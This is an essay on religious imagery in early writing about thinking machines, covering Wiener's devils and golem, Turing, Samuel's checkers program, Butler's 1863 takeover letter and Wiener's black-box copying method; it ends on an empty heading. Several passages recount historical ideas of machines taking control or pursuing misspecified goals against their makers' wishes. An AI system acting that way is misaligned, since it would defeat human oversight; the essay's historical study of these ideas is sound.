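# Religious imagery in early writing on thinking machines, and what AI risk discourse took from it

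## Thinking machines and religious words, 1940s to 1960s

In the first two decades of the electronic computer, several of the people who built these machines or worked out their theory wrote about them in religious language, with references to God and the Devil, immortal souls, and clay servants brought to life by holy words. On the whole, they were not defending a creed. Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), asked his readers to consider knowledge, power and worship apart from any accepted theology, and Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), brought up a religious doctrine mainly to reject it. Some of the same images and arguments reappear in AI risk writing, meaning work from about 1990 onward which argues that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or destroy humanity. It is easy to misjudge how much the later writers took from the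 earlier ones without knowing which machines the earlier writers knew and why they used religious language.

### The machines and the people

"Thinking machine" was the period's loose term for any computer or automaton that people credited with thought or learning, and "electronic brain" was the popular name for the digital computer. The question of whether a machine can think is much older than either phrase. Grabiner (1986) recounts in *Computers and the Nature of Man* that Descartes and Pascal said no in the seventeenth century, Hobbes held that thought was mechanical, and La Mettrie later described man as a machine.

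In 1950, Turing attributed the interest in thinking machines at the time to the digital computer, which he described as made up of a store for information, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. He gave the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester as about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes in today's units, and said that even a thousand digits had been very rare until fairly recently.

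The machine that mattered most to Wiener was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which adjusted its measure of good play based on past games. According to Wiener, after a day or so of training it beat Samuel rather consistently, until he learned more about the game and could win again. Chess programs of the early 1960s played like a competent amateur at best, though Wiener's chess-playing friends expected master-level machines within ten to twenty-five years. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching key words to stock replies, and Grabiner describes Weizenbaum's shock when people believed it was thinking. These programs had modest abilities, and when writers of the period spoke of creators and creatures, they were mostly reasoning about where such machines might lead.

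Much of that reasoning belonged to cybernetics, Wiener's name (1948) for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He defined a machine as a device for turning incoming messages into outgoing ones, a description that can also fit a living thing. This overlap raised religious questions because learning and reproduction had seemed to distinguish living creatures, and people above all, from dead matter. If an engineer could describe both in terms that applied equally to circuits, some old distinctions between creator and creature needed reconsidering. Artificial intelligence became a separate field a little later; Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, date its formal birth to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College.

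Four names recur. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician, founded cybernetics and wrote a book on its bearing on religion. Alan Turing (1912–1954), a British mathematician, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person using only typed questions. John von Neumann (1903–1957), born in Hungary, worked out in the late 1940s how an automaton might build other automata more complex than itself. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician, coined the term "ultraintelligent machine". Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Bookmate reproduces, that Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team.

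### The religious vocabulary

Most of the borrowed religious words come from the Bible or from legends connected with it, and writers did not always use them as a believer would.

Genesis teaches that God made man in his own image. Wiener extended the idea to parents, who make children in their image, and then asked whether a machine could make another machine in the same way. In the Christian doctrine that Turing discussed, God gives people an immortal soul, and thinking depends on it. In Jewish tradition, a golem is a clay figure that holy words bring to life. In the best-known version, its maker is Rabbi Löw of Prague.

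An idol is an object that people make and then worship. Wiener's nearest equivalent was the "gadget worshiper", someone who admires machines for lacking human limits and uses them to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions. Wiener thought this wish to escape responsibility was very common, though hard to prove in any given case, and compared using machines this way to issuing blank cartridges to a firing squad.

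"Apocalypse" means the end of the world foretold in the Book of Revelation. Wiener used "apocalyptic terrors" to mean nuclear war, which people might start with the help of automation, though readers familiar with modern debates may expect the phrase to refer to machines rising against their makers.

A *deus ex machina*, literally a "god from the machine", is a stage device in which a god arrives to resolve the plot. Wiener used the phrase in this ordinary literary sense, for the magician who comes home in time to save the sorcerer's apprentice from drowning. Good (1965) used it literally in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Echoing the Book of Genesis, he thought it probable that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

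### Five jobs for a religious image

At least five uses of religious imagery are worth distinguishing, because treating a joke as a premise would be a mistake. A golem on a book's cover, for example, serves a different purpose from a golem in the middle of a proof.

One use of religious imagery was as an analogy within an argument. Wiener compared Samuel, who was beaten by his own program, to God in the Book of Job, who contends with a Devil he created, and asked whether any creator can play a significant game with his own creature.

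Religion can also appear as an objection that a writer answers. Turing described and replied to the view that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine. The theology in that passage is his opponents', even though he sometimes used their terms to argue against them.

Religious words also served as moral warnings. Wiener said that using automation for personal profit or to start a nuclear war was a sin, which he proposed to call "Simony or Sorcery". Simony is the buying and selling of church offices and the supernatural powers that go with them.

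Jokes are common too. Turing did not try to refute people who found the prospect of thinking machines too dreadful to believe in. He thought consolation was more appropriate, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls.

The last use of religious imagery is publicity. Penguin Random House describes *God & Golem, Inc.* by asking whether "God is to Golem as man is to Machines". In Wiener's text, a rabbi gives the golem life. The publisher's analogy makes God the maker by treating the golem as an unfinished Adam.

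A rough way to judge how much a religious image contributes is to remove it and see what is left. Wiener's warning about the gadget worshiper survives this quite well. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, listed among current fears the worry that the computer's neat, clean decisions would beguile people into giving up their duty to make important moral and social choices themselves. That is close to Wiener's worry without the worship, so the religious word seems to add more reproach than content. Without God, Wiener's analogy with Job and the Devil would lose its subject, because his declared purpose was to use machines to cast a little light on religious questions. Turing's theological objection also depends entirely on theology.

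### Telling inheritance from resemblance

A later writer on AI may sound like Wiener or Good without having got the idea from them. The best evidence of borrowing is a quotation or citation. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), for example, quotes Good by name on the ultraintelligent machine.

When a later writer repeats an image without citing the earlier one, a shared older source is often the likelier explanation. Wiener retold Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the fisherman and the jinni from the *Thousand Nights and a Night*, and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" to show that magic grants what people ask for and not what they intend. Anyone who uses those tales today could have learned them without reading about cybernetics. The same is true of many other stories. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on organism.earth, names Talos, the metal man who guarded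 Crete, and a brazen head that answered any question, along with Prometheus, Faust and Frankenstein.

The remaining possibility is independent reinvention, in which people reason from similar facts to the same conclusion without any contact. It is the hardest of the three to establish because it rests on an absence of evidence. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote on the discussion site LessWrong as lukeprog, gives a timeline of early AI risk ideas. He describes the ideas as passing from mind to mind over many decades, but he also hoped the history would help estimate how often people arrive at them independently. A chronological list is compatible with both inheritance and reinvention. Inheritance becomes more probable if a later text repeats a peculiar phrase or detail that appears in an earlier one and in no older source. Without such evidence, nobody knows whether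 the idea was inherited or reinvented.

Citation is unreliable when people forget where they read things. Wiener repeats the remark that a hen is merely an egg's way of making another egg, but admits he cannot remember whether Bernard Shaw or Samuel Butler made it.

### Butler's letter of 1863

In 1863 Samuel Butler was a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, and he had been reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which came out in 1859. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius".

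Butler begins by treating machines as a new kingdom of nature. He writes that the vegetable kingdom developed from the mineral, the animal kingdom came after the vegetable, and a mechanical kingdom has now appeared, which is advancing far faster than plants or animals do. Its earliest form is the lever, and its latest is the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*. In his account, usefulness to man shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. He compares the descent of watches from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to that of some small modern vertebrates from much larger ancestors.

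Butler forecasts that humans will eventually find themselves the inferior race, because every day they give machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he takes to be the mechanical counterpart of human intellect. Man will then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler expects machines to treat people kindly, since they will need people to feed them, repair them and above all help them reproduce. But people also depend on machines, and every day more people spend their lives tending them. He concludes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", and he takes any reply that this is impossible as proof that the servitude has already begun.

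The letter uses religious words when it predicts that future machines will know no "sin, shame, and sorrow" and when it calls those of 1863 "antediluvian", meaning from before Noah's Flood. The argument doesn't depend on these words. Without them, the letter would still describe a successor species and a growing dependence on machines, and still call for stopping while stopping is possible. The argument that machines would take over was therefore in print some eighty years before the electronic computer, and it rested on an analogy with evolution.

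It is unclear how seriously Butler meant the letter. He was at least partly enjoying himself when he looked forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines", so the letter is better evidence that the idea was available than that many Victorians worried about it.

The Press reprinted Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* in 1935 and described it as the first statement of ideas that he developed more fully in "The Book of the Machines", a group of chapters in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing knew the novel. Gonçalves (2023) relates in *Irony with a Point* that Turing said in a 1951 radio talk that we should at some stage have to expect the machines to take control, in the way that *Erewhon* describes. This explicit citation links one of the best-known early warnings by a computer pioneer to a source that argued from Darwin.

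The letter's recent fame is weaker evidence of influence, because people who already hold a view often look for earlier versions of it, and finding one does not show where they got the view. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew attention to the letter on social media, and Benj Edwards then reported on it for Ars Technica. Slashdot circulated the report under the title *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*.

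### What each kind of evidence can show

Published texts show what someone argued and in what words, but finding out what the public believed requires surveys. Turing thought it absurd to settle by Gallup poll whether machines can think, but a poll can show how many people thought they could. Natale and Ballatore summarise one such study, in which C. Dianne Martin (1993) drew on polls and newspapers. They themselves closely read about 200 articles from *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*. These articles show what researchers told an informed audience, though Natale and Ballatore concede that they cannot establish exactly who was in it. Citations show what one writer took from another, but only when the borrower acknowledged it. Recollections call for the most caution. Von Neumann's often-repeated remark that technological progress was approaching an "essential singularity" appears in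 Vinge's essay as a paraphrase by Stan Ulam, von Neumann's colleague, of a conversation between the two.

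## Norbert Wiener on God, the Devil and machines that learn

Wiener himself set out his religious comparisons at length in two books for general readers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) described the scientist as fighting a devil. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, which grew out of lectures and a seminar he gave in 1962, he imagined God playing a game against the Devil and asked whether God could lose.

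Wiener revised the earlier book in 1954, during the McCarthy years. Steve J. Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of the revision, found it more philosophical and less political than the original, and regretted the loss of some of its bluntness. The revision still contains plenty of politics, much of it in the passages about devils.

### Two devils

Wiener drew his devils from physics. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase in any closed system. Living things resist this for a while by taking in energy and information, and Wiener thought that some machines did the same more crudely. He was willing to call the surrounding disorder evil, without meaning that anyone intended it, and he could choose between two old doctrines of evil. St Augustine, the Christian theologian, saw evil as incompleteness, an absence of good. The Manichaeans, whose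 religion Augustine had followed as a young man and later attacked, saw it as an independent power at war with the good.

Wiener treated each doctrine's devil as an opponent and asked what tactics he called for. The Augustinian devil is only "the measure of our own weakness". People may need everything they have to find him out, but once they do, he does not change his ways just to confuse them again. The Manichaean devil is determined to win. He keeps his policy secret, changes it as soon as anyone begins to work it out, and bluffs like a poker player. Wiener wrote that the Augustinian devil is stupid by comparison. He took his account of bluffing from von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematical study of contests in which each side's best move depends on what the other side does. If a player never bluffs, opponents can read every large bet as a strong hand, so bluffing can be worthwhile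 even when a particular bluff fails.

Wiener thought that scientists face the stupid devil. He relied on Albert Einstein's remark, which he translated as "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean", and he took "the Lord" to cover the forces of nature, including those that people usually blame on the Devil. A physicist who climbs one range of mountains and sees another behind it has no reason to think that somebody put it there to spite him.

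This means a physicist can take his time, since nature will not discover his methods and change its own. His best moments count for most, whereas a chess player's worst moments do, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. Wiener cited himself as someone who could do effective work in science and still lose at chess through carelessness. He thought a scientist ought to be naive, even deliberately so, because one who thought like a detective would spend his career guarding against tricks that nature never plays. But naive scientists are easy to dupe in war and politics, where opponents do cheat.

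Wiener admitted that living things are an awkward case. A germ may mutate just when doctors seem to have beaten a disease, so that it at least appears to act on purpose. This example is more important than he recognized, because it shows that something can behave like the Manichaean devil without malice, as long as it changes in response to what people do.

Wiener thought Augustine's view of evil was hard to maintain and slipped easily into a hidden Manichaeanism that treats every obstacle as an enemy army. He saw this happening in crusades and holy wars, in religious orders built on a military model, and in the communist campaign against capitalism, although he believed Marx's own view had been Augustinian. He added that witch-hunts flourish when people cannot tell God's work from Satan's, and gave Stalin's police chief Beria and Senator Joseph McCarthy as examples.

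Wiener's distinction between the devils doesn't depend on theology. Game theory could already describe the difference between an obstacle that stays put, which calls for patience, and an adversary who adapts, which calls for caution. Drawing on Augustine and the Manichaeans let Wiener accuse both sides in the Cold War of heresy. He also argued that scientists have to take it on faith that nature obeys laws, because no amount of evidence can prove it. He counted Einstein's remark as a statement of that faith, which he said requires no religious dogma.

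### The pilot as a black box

Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, traces Wiener's idea of an opponent to the Second World War in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview for the magazine *Cabinet* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). In September 1940, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, and went to work on anti-aircraft fire. A shell could take twenty seconds to reach an aircraft, so a gunner had to aim where the aircraft would be by then, and a pilot who swerved would not be where a straight course would have taken him. Wiener's predictor followed an aircraft by radar for some tens of seconds, worked out statistically how it had been moving, and extrapolated its path. He treated the pilot and the aircraft together as a "black box", an engineer's term for a device that one can use without understanding how it works inside.

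The predictor had to start afresh with every pilot, because a record of one man's flying was a poor guide to another's. It never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Wiener's sponsors declined to renew his contract because they did not think the work practical enough. But the officials who came to see the device found its predictions uncanny, and on Galison's account Wiener came to believe that he had captured what people mean by intention.

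Galison says that the Allies pictured some enemies as subhuman monsters and others as anonymous figures far below a bomber, whereas Wiener's enemy was a cold calculator whose moves a machine could model. Galison treats Wiener's two devils as varieties of this calculating enemy. The Augustinian devil cannot change the rules, while the Manichaean devil can bluff and switch strategy. Galison also points out that Wiener soon analysed the Allied gunner in the same terms as the enemy pilot.

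The dates and the subject matter fit. Wiener explained feedback, the control of a machine by its actual results, with the example of a gun that swings slowly when its grease freezes. But when he returned to the two devils in the last chapter of the book, he began from more recent work by Benoit Mandelbrot and Roman Jakobson. They had described communication as a game that speaker and listener play together against confusion and deliberate jamming. The war may well have given Wiener the habit of seeing an opponent as a system to predict, but the devils look at least as much like products of game theory. The predictor is also an odd case under Galison's definitions. A pilot is a Manichaean opponent, able to feint left and break right, but the machine could succeed only to the extent that he flew like an Augustinian one.

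### A God who can lose

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener had to present God as beatable before the Devil could have a fair game against him. He began by objecting to taboos against mentioning God and man, or living beings and machines, in the same breath. He thought an honest enquirer should try out forbidden opinions and run a real risk of becoming a heretic.

Wiener began with an old riddle: can God make a stone so heavy that he cannot lift it? Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener compared the riddle to the mathematical problem of dividing infinity by infinity. If x and y both grow without limit, the ratio x/y stays at 1 when y equals x, approaches 0 when y equals x², and grows without limit when y equals the square root of x. "Infinity divided by infinity" therefore means nothing until somebody specifies how each quantity grows. Wiener thought that omnipotence and omniscience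 raised a similar problem, and he called arguing from such words the evasion of the "false superlative". He took the words as expressions of reverence for very great power and knowledge, from which nobody should expect exact deductions.

This step shows that omnipotence is hard to define, but not that God could lose. Thomas Aquinas had long before defined omnipotence as the power to do anything that involves no contradiction. A stone too heavy for an all-powerful being to lift is a contradiction, so being unable to make one does not limit God's power. Winning every game of checkers involves no contradiction, so Aquinas's God could still win them all.

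He then turned to games. Some, such as nim and tick-tack-toe, have a complete theory. A player who knows it can play without a mistake, and the game stops being interesting. Von Neumann had argued that chess and checkers also have such a theory in principle, though nobody had worked it out. Wiener concluded that an omniscient God would find them trivial.

In Wiener's reading of the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays against God for the soul of Job or the souls of mankind. Orthodox Jewish and Christian teaching holds that God made the Devil, so God is playing against his own creature. Denying this teaching implies two independent powers, which leads toward Manichaeism. If God is omnipotent, the Devil is a fool to play, which does not fit his reputation for subtlety. Wiener instead treated the contest as real, which means that God's power is very great but limited, and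 that the war in heaven "might have ended with Satan on the celestial throne".

In the earlier book, Wiener wrote that without at least an outside chance for Satan, Milton's battle would be about as interesting as professional wrestling. At that time he treated the wish for a fair fight as a temptation that draws people away from Augustine and towards the Manichaeans. In the later book he partly gave in to it by dropping God's omnipotence, though he still treated the Devil as a created being.

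The story of Job fits Wiener's scheme badly, because God decides how far the Devil may go in each trial, at first protecting Job's body and then only his life. Wiener said that a machine can learn a game only if there is a clear test of winning. His example of a contest without one was the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules. The wager over Job somewhat resembles that match, since one player decides what the other may do.

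### Samuel's creature

Wiener asked whether God can play a significant game with his own creature, then extended the question to limited creators. Experience could answer the extended question, however one reads the scripture, because an inventor who builds a game-playing machine is a limited creator. Samuel, who wrote a checkers program, was one such inventor.

To explain how the game-playing machine learned, Wiener first described one that cannot learn. This machine scores every legal move, for example by adding up what the move does for its command of the board, its mobility and its number of pieces, with a fixed weight for each. It plays the move with the highest score. Because the weights never change, an opponent who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it. A learning machine also keeps a record of its games. Between games it uses this record to evaluate the weights, favouring those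 that give high scores to the positions found mostly in winning games. In Wiener's example, the weights for command, mobility and pieces might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4.

To take an invented example, suppose that move A scores 3 points for command, 1 for mobility and 1 for pieces, while move B scores 2, 3 and 2. With weights of 9:4:4, A totals 35 and B totals 38, so the machine plays B. With weights of 10:3:2, A still totals 35 but B drops to 33, so the machine plays A. The new weights change how the machine plays against its opponent, even though the rules and the position are the same.

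In the earlier book's terms, a machine with fixed weights is an Augustinian opponent, and one that learns is closer to a Manichaean one. Wiener did not make this comparison, but he did say that a learning machine's opponent may find that old tricks stop working, and that the machine may develop "an uncanny canniness". Like the germ, the machine can do this without malice.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in eight or ten hours of playing time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without saying how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad. He chose not to add standard openings or other expert knowledge. The program could also play both sides of a game, which he found especially useful in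 the early stages of learning, so Wiener's picture of a machine that absorbs part of its personality from its opponent leaves out what it learned by playing itself.

Wiener also simplified when he wrote that learning machines do not play after the pattern of von Neumann's theory, in which each player assumes the best possible reply to every move until the game is over. Samuel's program did play this way for a limited number of moves. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and as many as twenty when captures were possible, and assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. It used the weighted scores to judge the positions where it stopped looking ahead. The omission does not weaken Wiener's argument, which needs only a program that learned and won, but the program won through a good deal of calculation as well as learned judgement.

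Wiener agreed in one sense with the objection that all the machine's intelligence came from its designer. But a designer who had foreseen all of the program's new habits should have beaten it easily, and for a long time Samuel could not. Samuel was no expert and later regained his lead, but Wiener thought this was beside the point because the machine had still learned to win.

### Would checkers do alone?

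Wiener's claim that an engineer can lose to his own machine does not depend on religion. A limited creator had already lost to his creature, and one case is enough to prove that it can happen. Wiener did not pretend that Job and Milton made this any more certain. He wanted to shed light on religion, and he admitted that he would have to force it into his frame, as an anatomist does violence with his knife.

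Samuel's defeat at checkers shows that a maker who cannot foresee everything may lose to what he has made, but not that God is such a maker, which the argument about false superlatives had to establish first. The defeat does remove one reason for thinking a contest between God and the Devil absurd, which is that a creature gets all its powers from its creator and so could never surprise him. Believers who already accept a limited God may find the story of Job easier to imagine with Samuel's example in mind, but the example is irrelevant to those who believe in an omniscient God, as Wiener's own remark about God and chess implies.

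The engineering side also has a gap, which I think is more serious for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about machines from rebel angels.

Samuel's checkers program outdid him at the job he had given it, but unlike Satan, who wants something that God does not want, it had no goal that differed from its maker's. Samuel himself decided that it should try to take pieces and avoid losing them, and he described this choice as in effect one of the instructions that define its task.

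Samuel made much the same point in public. In May 1960 *Science* published a warning about learning machines by Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, and Samuel replied there in September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces. He added that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set. He still disagreed with Wiener's article two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

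Samuel seems right about where the program's goal came from. His further claim, that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it, is hard to reconcile with his own result, since he put in some rules and a list of features and got a player that beat him. The checkers case partly supports both men, because the designer sets the task but may be unable to foresee how the machine will carry it out. Wiener sometimes went further, warning in a 1949 essay quoted by Vice that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible "defiance of our wishes".

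### Simony, sorcery and the gadget worshiper

In the second half of *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener turned to using religious ideas to judge engineers. He started by defending his trade. Two hundred years earlier, he said, the Inquisition would have dealt with any scholar who claimed to make machines that learned games or copied themselves. He thought people now disapproved of cybernetics much as they had once disapproved of sorcery, and that they were wrong to, because studying automata is a legitimate form of curiosity. Then he asked what had been wrong with sorcery.

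Wiener answered with the example of the Black Mass, a blasphemous version of the Catholic rite. He pointed out that its participants are more orthodox than they look. They agree with the Church that an ordained priest turns bread into the body of Christ, that the consecrated bread can work further miracles, and that a priest keeps this power even after the Church has defrocked him. But they want the miracles for themselves, and the sin is to use a power that is good in itself for private ends. In the New Testament, Simon Magus tries to buy such a power from St Peter. Wiener enjoyed imagining how puzzled Simon must have been when Peter refused, and compared him to an industrialist who makes an inventor a generous offer for an invention and is turned down.

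Wiener allowed that his readers might no longer feel bound to serve the glory of God, but he said that using great powers for base purposes would still be the "full moral equivalent" of sorcery and simony. His argument therefore no longer depended on God. The comparison with the Mass was still useful because it places the fault in the use of the power, not in the power itself. This let Wiener condemn push-button war without condemning computers or the people who studied them.

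Wiener's chief sinner is the gadget worshiper, a type of boss who surrounds himself with meek subordinates and is delighted to find that machines can replace even those. A machine never talks back or gives him a questioning glance when he comes close to doing wrong. Wiener knew the type best from American business but said that it existed under communism as well. His examples of the wish to escape responsibility include shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat, and Adolf Eichmann's defence at his trial. He also predicted that the official who starts the next atomic war will ease his conscience in the same way. None of the past cases involves a computer, and Wiener named no engineer or officer who had hidden behind one. The gadget worshiper is believable, but Wiener did not show how common the type was.

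He had worried about such people for years. In December 1948 Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a governing machine that would make the state the best-informed player in every human game, able to beat all the others. Wiener replied that the machine was far too crude to take control by itself, and that the real danger was a group of people using such machines to control everyone else. Dubarle had argued mostly from game theory, and it was Wiener who turned to religious imagery, devoting his next chapter to devils.

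Scholars of religion have read Wiener's purpose differently. Modern (2022), in *Bad Brains*, holds that Wiener wanted cybernetics to rationalise religion and treated cybernetics as a kind of revelation. Modern also says that, for Wiener, the human use of human beings had gone from a "pious hope" to a "working technique", but Wiener's preface applies those phrases to the ideas of cybernetics, which engineers, biologists and doctors had begun to use. Wiener's account of the gadget worshiper shows that he did not think society had learned to use people well. Braiterman, in *Cybernetics (God and Golem)*, stays closer to the text. He says Wiener wanted to break the taboo on comparing machines with living things and also to keep the human element when people and machines work together.

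### "Render unto man"

In the Gospels Jesus tells his questioners to render unto Caesar the things that are Caesar's, and unto God the things that are God's. Wiener adapted the line to divide things between man and the computer, leaving out God. He meant it as a policy for people and computers working together, as far from gadget worship as from the view that any mechanical aid to thought is blasphemy.

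Wiener wanted computers to do fast, uniform work and people to choose the purposes. People were also to keep tasks that involve vague ideas, such as writing a poem, because he thought a computer would have to reject such material as formless. For translation, he proposed that a machine offer many versions of a sentence and an expert choose among them. In medicine, a machine might pick out facts for a doctor to consider, but he expected that a closed system that completed the diagnosis alone would sooner or later cause many deaths. Computers have since taken on much of the vague work he reserved for people. His claim that people should choose the purposes does not depend on what computers can do, and it has lasted better.

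Stating a purpose correctly is hard, and Wiener expected automation to be as literal as the magic in the old tales he cited. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory as the rules define it, even if its own side perishes, unless the definition includes that side's survival. Samuel's checkers program provides a harmless example. If he had reversed the sign of the term for pieces, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

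Wiener came to this view of learning machines by stages. In the 1954 text he used "literal-minded" only for machines that cannot learn. He compared those that can to a djinnee, who is under no obligation to decide as people would wish. The war-game warning from his 1960 article is quoted in a LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. By 1964 he expected learning machines in particular to be literal-minded.

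Wiener wanted to keep people in the loop while there was still time to turn back. He said he would have hated to ride in the first car to steer itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. He did not think fail-safe devices were enough, since they guard only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. He could make these points without theology. When the question of computers getting the upper hand came up in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that there was a danger and called it "essentially intellectual laziness".

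### The golem's two appearances

Apart from the title, a search of *God and Golem, Inc.* finds the word "golem" in only two passages. In one, Wiener is explaining how a scholar might have escaped the Inquisition, and he recalls that Rabbi Löw persuaded the Emperor Rudolf that his incantations had brought clay to life. Wiener's point is about patronage, and he then remarks that an inventor whose magic was useful to a computing-machine company could cast black spells until doomsday without the least personal risk.

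The other passage is on the last page, where Wiener calls the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem. He adds that he has already said so, although he had not said it outright earlier in the book. The golem does not run out of control in either passage. Wiener uses the jinni, the apprentice's broom and the monkey's paw to give that warning. He justified the title by saying that he had discussed creative activity under a single heading, from God down to the machine, including machines that make other machines in their own image.

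## Wiener and von Neumann on machines that reproduce

Wiener extended the biblical phrase "in his own image" from God to parents and then to machines, and he explained why religious people might resist the last step. People who want to glorify God above man, and man above matter, find it natural to assume that no machine can make another in its own image. They see this power as belonging to living things and as related to the difference between a creator and a creature.

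Wiener thought the assumption was false and tried to refute it with an existence proof. He described one method by which machines could reproduce, without suggesting that it was the only method or that living things use it. He warned readers not to take it for a complete model of divine creation, though he thought it shed some light on the subject.

### Two kinds of image

The phrase "in his own image" is of little use to an engineer without a definition of "image". Wiener began with the Greek legend of Pygmalion, a sculptor who carved a statue, Galatea, in the likeness of his ideal woman. The statue was a pictorial image, which only looks like its original. When the gods brought Galatea to life, she became an operative image, which performs the functions of its original and may or may not look like it. A digital watch, for instance, is an operative image of a pendulum clock as far as telling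 the time goes.

A pictorial copy sometimes works as an operative one. A lathe that traces a model gunstock makes a usable gunstock, but only because a gunstock's purpose is so simple. Wiener was more impressed by printed circuits, then in wide use. A press prints the picture of a circuit in metallic ink, and the picture itself functions as the circuit.

Wiener considered operative likeness much deeper than pictorial likeness, because an operative image can replace its original in action. He defined machines by their incoming and outgoing messages, so one machine is an operative image of another if it gives the same output for every input. Reproduction in this sense means getting a second machine to respond as the first does.

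### Copying a box without opening it

Wiener gave the technical version of his method in a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* (1948) for the second edition in 1961. Like his wartime work on pilots, the method starts with a black box. It aims to turn a white box, a device of known structure, into an operative image of the black box without looking inside the black box.

The experimenter first needs a test input. Engineers could test a linear circuit, in which adding two inputs adds the two outputs, with pure oscillations of different frequencies. This fails for nonlinear circuits, because they generally don't turn an oscillation into another of the same kind. Wiener used random noise, which engineers could already produce with commercial generators that relied on the irregular arrival of electrons in an electric current. Over a long enough time, such noise comes close to any possible input,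 so the statistics of a box's response to it determine how the box will respond to anything else. The noise also has no pattern of its own, so any pattern in the output comes from the box.

The next requirement is a stock of standard white boxes that are closed, normal and orthogonal. Closed means that the experimenter can approximate any machine of the relevant kind by adding up the boxes' outputs in the right proportions. Normal means that standard noise produces an output whose square averages 1. Orthogonal means that if the same noise goes into any two of the boxes, the product of their outputs averages zero.

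The experimenter now feeds the same noise to the black box and to one of the white boxes, multiplies their outputs at each moment, and averages the product. That average is the white box's coefficient, or how much of it the copy needs. The method works because the black box's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of all the white boxes. Multiplying this sum by one white box's output and averaging removes every other term, because the boxes are orthogonal, and leaves exactly that box's weight, because they are normal.

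Strictly, the average should cover every possible run of noise, which is impossible. Wiener relied on a theorem that, for this kind of noise, the average over one indefinitely long run equals this average with probability 1. A capacitor can do the averaging because its voltage is proportional to its accumulated charge.

In the procedure so far, an engineer has to read each coefficient and build the copy. Wiener replaced the engineer by having the readings set potentiometers (adjustable resistors, like the one behind a volume dial) that control how much each white box contributes to the total. A blank machine capable of many patterns of behaviour then takes on the pattern of the black box.

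Nobody sold these white boxes ready-made, and Wiener admitted that the multipliers cost more than he would have liked, but he thought the cost mattered less than whether the method was possible. Dennis Gabor of Imperial College, London, had a similar method, and Wiener reported that one of Gabor's students had invented a cheap and effective multiplier.

### A worked example

Wiener left the mathematics out of his book on religion, but a small invented case is enough to show why the method works. Suppose that the noise at any moment is a number x drawn from the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The black box turns x into

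y = 2x + 3x²

but the experimenter does not know this. The white boxes produce 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2.

For this noise, x and x³ average 0, x² averages 1 and x⁴ averages 3. The third white box is normal because its squared output averages (3 − 2 + 1)/2 = 1. It is also orthogonal to the other two.

Multiplying y by 1 gives 2x + 3x², which averages 3. Multiplying y by x gives 2x² + 3x³, which averages 2. Multiplying y by the third white box gives (2x³ − 2x + 3x⁴ − 3x²)/√2, which averages (9 − 3)/√2, or about 4.24.

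| White box | Average of its product with y | What it adds to the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x | 2 | 2x |
| (x² − 1)/√2 | 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 | 3x² − 3 |

The last column adds up to 2x + 3x², so the copy does exactly what the black box does. The black box might have quite different wiring that computes y by multiplying x by 2 + 3x, and the experimenter would never find out.

The third white box has to be more complicated than plain x². The product of x² and y averages 9, and a machine that used 9 as the setting would be badly wrong. The experimenter could not leave the third box out either. With only the first two, the copy would compute 3 + 2x, which has the smallest average squared error those boxes allow but misses the original's curve entirely.

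This black box responds only to its current input. Wiener's method also covered machines whose output depends on past inputs. His white boxes applied Hermite polynomials, such as (x² − 1)/√2, to a set of numbers that summarise the input's history.

### Inherited errors

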